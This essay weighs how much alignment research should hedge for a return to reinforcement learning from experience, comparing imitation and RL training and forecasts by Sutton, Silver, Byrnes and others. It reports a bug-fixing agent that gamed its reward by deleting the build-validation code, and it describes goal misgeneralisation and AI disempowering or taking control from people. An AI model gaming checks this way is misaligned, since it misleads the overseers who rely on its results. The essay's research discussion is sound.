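# How much alignment research should prepare for a return to reinforcement learning from experience

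## The two ways of training AI and the choice facing alignment researchers

AI alignment research deals with AI systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the worst case as a highly capable system that can reach such a goal more easily by disempowering people. Most alignment research today is about large language models, which get much of their ability by imitating text that people wrote. Some researchers expect the strongest future systems to get most of their ability by acting in an environment and learning from the results instead.

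A funder or research lead therefore has to divide people and money between the two before anyone knows how the most capable systems will learn, because researchers take years to build expertise and grants commit money in advance. If she puts everything into language models, the work may not apply to the most capable systems, while putting a lot into the alternative leaves fewer people studying the systems that companies already sell. How much harm either mistake would do depends partly on how different the two kinds of training are, which is easiest to see by following a single task through both.

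### One software bug, two kinds of training

Suppose a company's code stops building after someone changes it. An engineer reads the error log, finds that the project specifies the wrong version of a library, edits a file and runs the build again. Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair*, trained a model to do this job at LinkedIn, using about 1,000 real failures. They started from Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output), and gave it tools for reading and writing files, running commands and launching a build.

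Imitative learning means training a model to reproduce human-made data. Its largest form is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning is much the same procedure on a small set of chosen examples. For the bug, what goes in is the error log together with a recording of a run that fixed it. At each step of the recording the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program checks how much probability went to the token that actually came next:

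loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

In this formula, x is the error log and other context, and yₜ is the t-th token of the recording. A recorded token to which the model gave probability 0.2 adds 1.61 to the loss; at probability 0.8 it would add only 0.22. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the total loss. Zhu and colleagues did this with 311 successful runs, computing the loss only on the agent's own output and not on the instructions or the tools' replies. This training made the model more likely to issue the commands in the recordings, but gave it no feedback on whether its own fixes would work.

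(The recordings came from GPT-4.1 and from Qwen3-32B itself, so the human data was second-hand. The procedure would be identical with recordings of engineers.)

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to higher reward become more likely. Here the model receives only the error log and its context. It makes its own attempt, of up to 30 steps in the LinkedIn set-up, and then the build runs. The whole attempt gets a single reward, which is 1 if the build succeeds and 0 if it fails. Zhu and colleagues chose an algorithm that has the model make several attempts at each problem, four in their case, and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If one attempt in four succeeds, the average is 0.25, so the success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempt more likely and those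 in the failures less likely. If all four fail, their rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from that group.

Imitation and RL both adjust the weights in small steps and share much of their machinery, but the behaviour they reinforce comes from different places. Imitation corrects the model at every token, always towards a run that somebody or something else has already produced. RL supplies far less information per run, but that information is about the model's own conduct, so RL can strengthen tactics that appear in no recording. Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on RL, draws the same distinction in *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, where he says that RL involves experience, while supervised learning works from "special training data".

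At LinkedIn, the imitation and RL stages had visibly different effects. Imitation brought the small model to a 12.3% repair rate, against 15.1% for GPT-4.1, a gap within statistical noise. After RL, launching builds made up 71% of the agent's tool calls and upgrading dependencies 14%, and it had learned to rerun a build when the infrastructure was flaky. The result is fairly narrow, since 81% of the errors in the data were dependency problems. Neither the imitation-trained version nor the RL-trained version did well in the other's test environment.

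Developers often use the methods in sequence. The LinkedIn team ran RL on top of the imitation-trained model because that starting point worked better. *ExecCritic* (2026), a more recent coding agent, also learns first from a stronger model's recorded runs and then through RL on test outcomes.

### Where the reward comes from

"Reinforcement learning" covers several quite different arrangements, and much of the difference lies in who or what produces the score.

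In RL from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is based on human opinion. For example, an engineer picks the better of two proposed patches, and a separate reward model learns to predict such choices. Its predictions then serve as the reward, and no one has to run the code. Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, call this "human prejudgement" because the rater scores the action without seeing its consequences.

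RL from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, which gives the quantity to maximise as the average of

v(x, y) − β · KL(model ‖ starting model)

where v is a fixed bonus (10 in that work) if answer y to prompt x is correct, and 0 otherwise. The KL term measures how far the model has drifted from where it started, and β sets the price of drifting. Lambert, in *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture on current training methods, uses the sum of the primes below 20 as an example: the answer 77 earns the reward. For a bug, the check is usually a set of tests. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) rates running the tests as the most faithful reward for this kind of work, with similarity to a known patch or a learned preference as cheaper supplements.

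Learning from experience is RL in which most of the training data comes from the agent's own interaction with an environment. Its advocates also want the reward to be grounded, meaning measured from what happens in the environment. For example, a bug-fixing agent might release a patch and receive a reward based on the program's crash rate over the following month. People can also provide grounded rewards by reporting the consequences of what the agent does. In an example from Silver and Sutton, a user eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty. An expert's grade of the recipe would not be grounded, because the expert judges it before seeing the result.

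These categories overlap. RLVR on code already has a narrow kind of grounded reward, because passing a test is a real event on a computer, even though people generally chose the bug and wrote the test. Lambert warns that the sharp distinction between RLHF and RLVR is mainly a teaching device, and that developers now mix verifiable checks, written rubrics and other scores in the same training process.

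### What an agent learns, and two ways it goes wrong

The reward function is the rule that scores what the agent did. The value function is the agent's learned estimate of the reward to come. In chess, the reward function may give no score until checkmate, but a value function estimates the chances of winning from the position on move 20, so training can distinguish good moves from bad ones long before the game ends. *Tulu 3* trained a separate value model, but some recent methods don't train one. The LinkedIn team's algorithm, for example, used the group average instead.

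Continual learning is learning that happens during use and lasts. Developers normally train a language model and then freeze it, so an agent that works out on Monday which library is breaking the build has the same weights on Tuesday. If the agent learned continually, its weights would have changed. Shah and colleagues built a small example in which an agent earns reward by chopping down trees on a grid and never stops learning. The trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. The agent became good at chopping, cleared almost everything, earned almost no reward for a long time and only then learned to leave enough trees. When the experimenters set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct, so learning to leave some standing could no longer help.

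Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is getting a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. This happened in the LinkedIn project when Zhu and colleagues extended the RL run from 1,000 steps to 3,000. The agent raised its success rate to 65% by deleting the code that validated the build. Their full system used a second language model to review each change, but they had switched it off for RL training and relied on manual spot checks.

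Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an AI learns a goal that fits the training reward but departs from it in new situations. It can happen even when the reward function is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is 10 points for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end. Going right and getting the coin had earned identical rewards, so training did not distinguish between the two goals. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

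This failure can also happen without RL. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples in which it had to ask for two unknown values before evaluating an expression. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model still asked "What's 6?"

### How reinforcement learning left the centre and came back

In the 2010s, RL produced many of the best-known results in AI. Agents matched or beat strong human players at Atari games, Go, chess, poker, StarCraft II and Dota 2. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself with only the rules as input, and found strategies that changed how people play. But these games were closed worlds with a simulator and an exact score. Silver and Sutton, who advocate the approach, concede that such agents never progressed to open-ended problems where the reward is hard to state.

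Language models made that jump differently, by learning from human text, which already contains examples of a huge variety of tasks. As developers moved to language models, they came to use RL only as a finishing step, mostly in the form of RLHF. An analogy Yann LeCun made in 2016, which Lambert still teaches, fits this arrangement: learning by prediction is the cake, supervised learning is the icing, and RL is the cherry on top.

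Reinforcement learning (RL) began to play a larger part in training language models in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out long working before it answers. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, along with R1-Zero, a variant made by applying RL directly to a pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning. Developers soon extended the method from mathematics and code to agents that use tools over many steps. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists DeepSWE, which was rewarded only for verified completion of a software task, and Qwen3-Coder, which was trained in 20,000 environments running in parallel.

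The "return" to RL is a matter of degree. RL never disappeared from language models, because RLHF is RL. The revival also depends on imitation in pretraining. Lambert reports that, by several accounts, RL for reasoning only became workable around 2024, once pretrained models had reached a certain level. The dispute is over how much of future systems' ability will come from RL, and whether RL will still need to build on imitation.

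### Three paths

Future AI systems could fall anywhere between learning mostly from imitation and learning mostly from experience, but three paths within that range differ enough to plan for separately. On the language-model path, systems still get most of their capabilities from imitating human data, and reinforcement learning (RL) refines those capabilities. On the mixed path, systems start as language models but gain most new capabilities from RL and continual learning. On the experience-first path, the strongest systems learn mainly from experience, with little or no imitation of human data.

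| What an observer could check | Language-model path | Mixed path | Experience-first path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point of training | Pretraining on human text | Pretraining on human text | Little or no human data |
| Training stage behind most new capability | Pretraining and fine-tuning on examples | RL, and learning during use | RL from the beginning |
| Origin of the practice tasks | Largely people | Increasingly the system and its environment | The environment |
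| Weights after release | Frozen until the next version | Increasingly updated in use | Updated throughout the system's life |

The starting point separates the experience-first path from the other two fairly cleanly. AlphaZero would count as experience-first, within board games. The border between the language-model and mixed paths is harder to locate, and a system built by Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, shows what lies on the far side of it. They give a model a code repository with no bug reports and no instructions for running the tests. The model plays two roles, planting bugs and repairing them. The repairer receives +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The planter receives 1 − 1.8s, where s is the share of repair attempts that succeed, so a bug that a quarter of attempts can fix pays 0.55. A valid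 bug that every attempt fixes, or none does, costs 0.8, and an invalid one costs 1. (Scoring difficulty in this way turned out to help only slightly, compared with just checking that the bug was valid.)

Nobody writes the problems or the solutions during that stage. But people wrote the repositories, and the model was already a 32-billion-weight language model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning. The model is therefore a small example of the mixed path, except that its weights do not keep changing once it is in use.

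How developers split computing power between pretraining and RL is an obvious but imperfect guide to how much each contributes to a frontier system's abilities, because a long RL run may mostly draw out abilities that pretraining had already put there. Lambert lists both the future split and whether RL discovers anything new among the field's open questions.

A hedge is research that is valuable mainly if the mixed or experience-first path occurs. The carry-over fraction is the share of its value that a project keeps if a path other than the one it was designed for occurs. For example, a project worth 10 units on the language-model path, for which it was designed, and 4 on the experience-first path has a carry-over fraction of 0.4 between those paths. The closer this fraction is to 1 across existing alignment work, the less a funder loses by guessing the wrong path, and the weaker the case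 for funding a separate hedge.

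## The case that progress will return to learning from experience

The forecast behind the mixed and experience-first paths comes mainly from career RL researchers. Its most influential version is *The Bitter Lesson*, in which Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin".

### An argument from the history of AI

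Laid out as premises and a conclusion, Sutton's argument is roughly this:

1. The cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially, so much more of it becomes available within slightly more time than a typical research project takes.
2. Researchers often build their own knowledge of a problem into their systems, and this always helps in the short term.
3. In the long run such systems plateau, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress.
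4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search and learning.

So researchers should build in only the methods for finding knowledge, and leave the system to find the knowledge itself.

He cites four cases as evidence. The program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, except that programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers also eventually abandoned their hand-designed features.

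Four fields that Sutton chose himself can't establish a law. The winning systems also included some human design, since he notes that modern vision networks still build in convolution, which applies the same detector across the whole image. The bigger problem for planning is that the argument includes no dates. Someone who drew the right lesson from chess in 1997 would still have waited two decades for a similar result in Go.

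### Whether language models follow the lesson

Many people who build language models think the essay supports their work. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) describes it as close to a biblical text among these researchers, who ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it benefits automatically from added computation. They assume that language models easily meet this standard, because the models keep improving as developers add computation.

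Sutton isn't sure that language models bear out his bitter lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Patel put this common reading to him. Sutton agreed that language models are a way of using massive computation, but only "up to the limits of the Internet", and said they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another case where researchers relied on human knowledge and lost. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview by Sequoia Capital, he called them both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they scaled enormously at first but he thinks the finite internet will eventually hold them back.

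Sutton's 2019 essay offers support to both sides. He counted speech recognition as a victory for computation, even though the winning networks learned from "huge training sets" of human speech, because nobody had written the rules by hand. A model trained on web text looks much the same. But he ended the essay by asking for agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and pretraining is largely a way of absorbing what people have discovered.

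The two readings depend on different predictions about whether language models will keep improving, so the wording can't settle which is right. Language models will look in hindsight like the hand-built chess programs if relying on human data stops them from improving, and like the lesson's best example if developers keep finding ways to turn computation into ability without much new human data.

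One such way might be synthetic data, which is training material that a program generates. Sutton calls relying on it "a big mistake". Khurram Javed, his former student and now his business partner, explained to Sequoia Capital that somebody has to decide which synthetic data is good, so human expertise is still the bottleneck. To train a drone to navigate by echolocation like a bat, engineers would first have to work out what the right data looked like, unless the drone learned from its own flights.

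This argument rests on what Sutton and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains other agents. On this view, whatever an agent knows is a rough approximation that it must keep adjusting to the part of the world it is currently in, and no fixed training set or simulator can do this in advance. Their interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and do well. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to build those simulators and then correct them each time the cars did worse than expected on the road. He thereby conceded that simulation works, which leaves a dispute about how much engineering work it takes people. That work would shrink if AI systems learned to build the simulators.

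### What experience is supposed to add

Silver and Sutton apply this line of thought to current systems. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he compares human data to "a kind of fossil fuel" that has provided an amazing shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable alternative.

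Silver and Sutton make three claims about why human data imposes a ceiling, and each needs different evidence. They say that AI developers have used up most of the data that could improve a strong agent, or soon will, which can be checked by measuring how much of that data remains. They also say that new theorems and technologies lie outside existing human knowledge, so existing data can't contain them. Finally, they say that an agent rewarded by human raters can't discover a strategy the raters fail to appreciate.

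The claim about new knowledge is weaker than it looks, because a model could reach a theorem that nobody has written down by recombining things that people have. Silver and Sutton also say only that imitation "in isolation" is unlikely to reach superhuman ability across many important tasks. Leading developers already add RL to imitation, so the ceiling argument applies to a method they no longer use on its own.

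Their main evidence that learning from experience can produce breakthroughs is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in a formal language, where a program can check each step. It started from around 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years. Its RL algorithm then generated about 100 million more by interacting with the proof checker, and it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the proof checker's feedback is as exact as the rules of chess. Sutton himself told Patel that mathematics differs from the physical world, because working out the consequences of assumptions is closer to ordinary planning, while "the empirical world has to be learned". By his own account, then, success in mathematics is poor evidence about the harder problem of learning how the physical world works.

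Silver and Sutton describe an agent with four features that current language models mostly lack. If its job were to find a stronger material, it would learn from one stream of experience lasting months or years, whereas a chatbot that answers a question about alloys typically carries little or nothing over to the next conversation. The agent would take steps that bring no immediate gain but help it reach its goal later. It would act on the world directly by running code, reading sensors and operating a robotic arm in a laboratory. Its reward would be based on measurements such as tensile strength.

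The agent could also reason in ways that people don't. It might build a world model, a learned model that predicts the results of its actions, and plan with that instead of thinking in sentences. Silver and Sutton defend this by arguing that an AI trained to reproduce human reasoning 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and one trained 300 years ago in Newtonian terms. People got past each way of thinking by making hypotheses and running experiments, which a system that only copies human reasoning can't do.

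However, real experiments are slow. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a drug trial can't be sped up, and they allow the strength measurement in the materials example to come from a simulator. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that any simulation is "microscopic" compared with the real world. If experiments are slow and simulations are that limited, learning from experience should advance fastest in software, where actions are quick and consequences are easy to record, and much more slowly in laboratories.

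### Why it might work now when it stalled before

Silver and Sutton believe that RL now has what it lacked in the 2010s, when it was mostly limited to games. Agents can now operate a computer through the same screen and keyboard that people use, which gives them an open-ended environment without anyone having to build one. RL methods also now work on open-ended reasoning problems, and Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof and DeepSeek's R1 as examples.

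That leaves the reward, since nobody can write an exact score for "improve my fitness". Silver and Sutton propose to make the reward function itself a neural network. It would take in the agent's dealings with the user and the environment, and put out a single number. For the fitness goal it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the user's reported satisfaction would then adjust the combination. A small amount of human feedback could in this way direct a large amount of learning. (Whether it would also keep the agent safe is a separate dispute, which Silver and Sutton have with the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes.)

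The paper's account of the environment is more convincing than its account of the reward. Agents that use computers already exist, but the paper only sketches the adjustable reward function and reports no experiment with it. The difficulty of stating a reward was one of the two things that confined earlier agents to games.

### Building on language models or starting over

The agents that operate computers are language models, so Silver and Sutton's explanation of why the shift would come now depends heavily on the technology they expect learning from experience to overtake. They seem comfortable with that, writing that the transition may already have started within language models and that an agent could use a language model's computations to choose its actions while planning. Their paper doesn't require abandoning pretraining, and it supports the mixed path at least as well as the experience-first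 one.

Sutton goes further in interviews. Patel suggested that imitation gives a model a reasonable first idea of how to approach problems, which RL can then improve. Sutton disagreed, arguing that prior knowledge has to be a first guess at some truth, and that a model trained to say what people say has no goal, so nothing it says is right or wrong. Patel replied that models that had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that they could have a goal there, but said that mathematics was different.

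A pretrained model may have no goal, but his objection fails once developers add a reward. The model's habits then serve as guesses about how to earn that reward, and RL can reinforce the ones that work. When a LinkedIn team trained a bug-fixing agent, RL worked better starting from a model trained by imitation.

Sutton's other argument is historical. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but in practice "it has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that this is because researchers become attached to the human-knowledge approach. If so, a company could avoid the problem by managing its research differently.

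The effect of removing human data is easiest to see in Go. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, write that AlphaGo Zero removed human games from training entirely and that its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. But DeepMind's 2017 paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, also reports on AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm and network design but began with human games. Master reached 4,858, compared with 5,185 for Zero. So most of the improvement came from better methods. Dropping human data accounts for at most about 330 points, and Master's use of some hand-designed inputs may explain part of that gap. Human data gave Master no long-run advantage, but Master still became far stronger than the program that had beaten the world's best players.

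By 2026 Sutton and Javed were stating their objection more narrowly. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers can do as much pretraining as they like, but that he objects to freezing the model afterwards. The technical obstacle to continued learning is catastrophic forgetting, where updating all of a model's weights on one new example damages what it learned earlier. Developers can avoid this by collecting examples from many users and updating on the whole batch, as Javed believes the coding tool Cursor does, but that won't teach one user's copy of the model something specific to that user.

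Sutton proposes to give every weight its own step size. A training update then takes the form

new wᵢ = wᵢ − αᵢ · gᵢ

where gᵢ is the rate at which the error rises as weight wᵢ increases, and αᵢ sets how far that weight moves. The system learns the values of αᵢ as well as the weights, so most weights would have tiny step sizes and survive a new example almost unchanged. A companion method, continual backpropagation, keeps adding fresh units with random weights, because ordinary training uses up its initial supply of variety. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" with such ideas. Javed doubts, however, that anyone could apply them to an existing model, since the network has to learn how to learn from the beginning. Their plan therefore allows pretraining but would still mean training a new foundation model.

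Even then, a major capability would be missing. Sutton said in the same interview that he knew of no system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it. Javed narrowed this claim to models built from abstractions the system discovered for itself. The narrower claim is easier to defend because Silver's MuZero learned the model it used to plan in Go, chess and Atari games.

### The human brain as an existence proof

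Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, reaches a similar forecast from neuroscience in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) and *Foom & Doom* (2025). Humans invented language, farming, science and industry with no earlier civilisation's writings to copy. Human brains are physical machines, so some learning algorithm can do this. Byrnes thinks language models lack it, because so much of their competence comes from text recording what people had already invented. He expects researchers to find the algorithm, or something like it, and believes it will be a form of RL in which the system learns a model of the world and plans with it.

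Byrnes regards this as very dangerous. He thinks nobody knows how to give such a system a reward function that would make it care about people, and he'd much prefer the discovery to come late. So his forecast can't be wishful thinking about a favoured research programme, though that is a fair suspicion about Sutton and Silver. But his forecast isn't fully independent evidence, because Sutton also argues from animals. He told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Both men draw on the observation that brains learn without a training set of correct actions.

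Karpathy disputes how much that observation shows. According to thezvi's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he argues that animals don't start from nothing, because evolution has already given them a great deal, and that they use RL only for tasks that don't involve much intelligence. Pretraining on human text might then be a practical substitute for evolution. Byrnes reasonably answers that most of the human brain, including the cortex, appears to learn its contents within a lifetime. The genome is also too small to hold much specific knowledge, at around 3 billion letters or less than a gigabyte. But evolution could have encoded a very good learning algorithm and set of drives in far less space than that, and it took hundreds of millions of years to find them.

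An existence proof doesn't show how long people will take to find the algorithm, or rule out language models reaching the same abilities in another way, as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. A brain-like learner with access to the internet would presumably read it, so even Byrnes's algorithm might be used in a system that draws on plenty of human text.

### What backers have staked

The largest commercial bet on the experience-first path is Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that Silver leads. Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a statement from the company's lawyers, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5.1 billion, including the new money, and calls the round Europe's largest seed financing to date. Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round. SiliconANGLE's *Ineffable Intelligence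 raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’* (2026) lists Nvidia, Google and the UK's Sovereign AI Fund among the other investors.

The plan is stricter than anything in Silver's paper with Sutton. Huang and Lin, the partners who made Sequoia's investment, describe it as "No pre-training. No imitation", with an agent that learns everything from motor skills to scientific breakthroughs in "a world built to teach it". That phrase implies that somebody will build the world and, by Sutton and Javed's argument about simulators, building it would bring human expertise back in.

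In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. In September it confirmed six senior hires, whom it calls cofounders. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that four of them came from Google DeepMind. Three had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players at StarCraft II, and one of them, Junhyuk Oh, will run RL. The company does not appear to have published a technical result yet.

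Sutton and Javed's company, Oak Lab in Toronto, is also new. Its goal, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, is an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Javed told Sequoia that this is impossible with current hardware but might be feasible in five to ten years. He and Sutton plan to hire slowly and hope to have much better continual learning within a couple of years.

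Several other start-ups want models that go on learning without giving up so much of the current approach:

- The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* reports that Jerry Tworek, who played a key role in OpenAI's reasoning models, left to start Core Automation because he thinks models hit a ceiling if they can't learn from live data.
- NeoCognition raised $40 million for agents that specialise on the job, as The Next Web's *NeoCognition raises $40M seed to build AI agents that specialise through experience* describes.
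- Adaption Labs raised $50 million for cheaper models that adapt to individual tasks, Fortune (2026) reports.

These sums are weak evidence that the forecast is true. Venture investors can profit even when most of their bets fail. If success would make Ineffable worth $1 trillion and failure would make it worth nothing, an investor would break even on average at a 0.5% chance of success, ignoring later dilution and the years of waiting. Huang and Lin themselves call the bet "genuinely contrarian" and the timeline uncertain. Nvidia and Google also supply the company's computing, so they gain from its spending whether or not the idea works, and Google builds leading language models as well.

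Ineffable's $1.1 billion makes it more likely that someone will try the experience-first approach at a serious scale. Until 2026, one could argue that RL without human data had stayed in games because nobody had paid to take it further. Ineffable now has the funding, and several of the people who built AlphaStar, to test whether money was the obstacle. A system that learned something like language or basic physics with no human data would be far better evidence for the approach than the company's valuation.

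## The case that language models will stay at the centre

Most of the companies that build today's strongest systems show no sign of giving up human data. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that some researchers at Google DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still think language models can go a long way. The argument for their view is that a model pretrained on human text is the best starting point for any further training, so improving such models is more likely to succeed than starting over.

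### Pretraining gives reinforcement learning something to reward

An agent that never earns any reward learns nothing from RL. Take LinkedIn's bug-fixing agent, and suppose that a repair depends on typing one particular command of 20 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000. A model with random weights would type it about once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. If a billion other commands would also work, the odds improve only to one in 10⁹¹. A pretrained model has already read a great many similar commands. If it gives each correct token a probability of 0.8, its chance of typing the whole command is

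0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012

or about one attempt in 87.

Small improvements in imitation then have large effects, because the probabilities multiply. At 0.9 per token the chance rises to 0.12, which is ten times higher. LinkedIn's algorithm learns from a problem only if its four attempts earn different rewards. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, that happens with probability

1 − (1 − p)⁴ − p⁴

which is about 5% for p = 0.012 and 40% for p = 0.12. (The real agent's repair rate was 12.3% when RL began. Real bugs vary in difficulty, so somewhat fewer than 40% of its groups would have been useful.)

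AlphaZero could start from nothing because every game of Go has a winner, even when both sides move at random, so its first games against itself produced some reward. Fixing a broken build involves no evenly matched opponent, so someone training an agent from nothing on software or science would have to supply easier tasks first, or rewards for partial progress, and arrange them to lead from random behaviour to competence. Ineffable Intelligence presumably plans something like this, since its investors describe a world built to teach the agent. Nobody has yet published a way to do this for open-ended work, whereas pretraining produces a usable starting point from text that already exists.

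The pretrained model that RL starts from also limits what RL can find. A tactic that this model almost never tries is as hard to discover as the 20-token command was for the random model. Human data could therefore still limit an agent after it stops imitating people.

### The record up to autumn 2026

Language models have kept improving during this debate. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports scores of 125.8 for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 142.3 for o1, from December 2024. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 167 for OpenAI's newest flagship in September 2026. The best score rose by about nine points a year from GPT-4 to o1, and by about 16 a year from GPT-5 to the newest flagship.

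Two individual benchmarks moved much faster:

- FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that the best score was about 5% in July 2025 and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch had corrected the problem set in between, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.
- ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into small, unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gives a best score of 0.5% at its March 2026 release in *ARC-AGI-3*, and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra six months later in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

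This record is strong evidence against the prediction that language models would have stalled by now. It is much weaker evidence about whether the language-model path or the mixed path is ahead, because a rising score doesn't show which stage of training raised it. Epoch dates the faster growth from April 2024, only months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and developers have put more into RL since.

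### Money, infrastructure and AI-run research

The companies behind these models can also spend far more than their challengers. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, which is about 660 times what Ineffable raised (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). But a data centre can run any kind of training, so the same companies could switch if learning from experience started to outperform learning from human text.

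The firms with the most computing power might be slow to switch from language models. According to The Decoder, Tworek, the founder of Core Automation, says that a company as commercial as OpenAI can no longer do the fundamental research that learning from live data requires. If he's right, commercial pressure could keep language models at the centre for years even if a better method were within reach, because these firms would be the last to look for it.

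Language models are also beginning to do AI research. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, though those ratings came from its own models. In an outside test, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

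If this work keeps improving, language models might fix their own weaknesses faster than a small company could build a rival from scratch. They might equally well discover the learning algorithm that Byrnes is worried about. In that case, language models would stay at the centre until they produced their replacement, and a funder who had planned only for language models would have little time to adjust.

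### The mixed path as a forecast of its own

Some researchers expect language models to remain central by gaining the abilities they now lack. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who spent 23 years in a laboratory that modelled brain function with neural networks, thinks there is a 50% to 90% chance that the first AI capable of taking control from humans will be an advanced language model with added faculties. These are lasting memory, executive function (planning and managing its own thinking over a long task), and metacognition (noticing when it is unsure or has made a mistake).

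He bases his account of memory on the brain. The hippocampus records experiences quickly and later replays the important ones, so that the slower-learning cortex can absorb them without overwriting what it has already learned. A language-model agent could work similarly, by writing notes as it goes and later fine-tuning on the most useful ones. Coding agents already keep notes and lists of goals, but fine-tuning on such notes is much less developed.

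In 2023 Herd expected that scaffolding, a program that calls a model repeatedly and supplies it with plans and memories, would soon produce capable agents. Early systems such as AutoGPT didn't become useful quickly, and he now says he largely misjudged the speed and order of events. He also grants that something like Byrnes's brain-like system could overtake language models, which is why his range is so wide.

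Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has made a similar forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task about as well as a person. He thinks AGI needs "one or two more big breakthroughs", according to *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, and suggests continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context and better long-term planning as candidates. None of these requires discarding pretraining.

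In *What comes after AGI?*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Genewein (2026) looks further ahead, to systems that outperform large organisations of experts. He lists four routes from AGI to that level: scaling up models and data, technological paradigm shifts, better coordination among many agents, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors. A Russian press summary, *Что будет после AGI* (2026), explains the attraction of scaling. If present trends continued, a task that needs $1 billion of computation today would cost about $1,000 in ten years, a roughly fourfold fall in price each year. Genewein thinks more and faster agents might be enough to reach some forms of superintelligence, though he doesn't think scaling guarantees every ability required.

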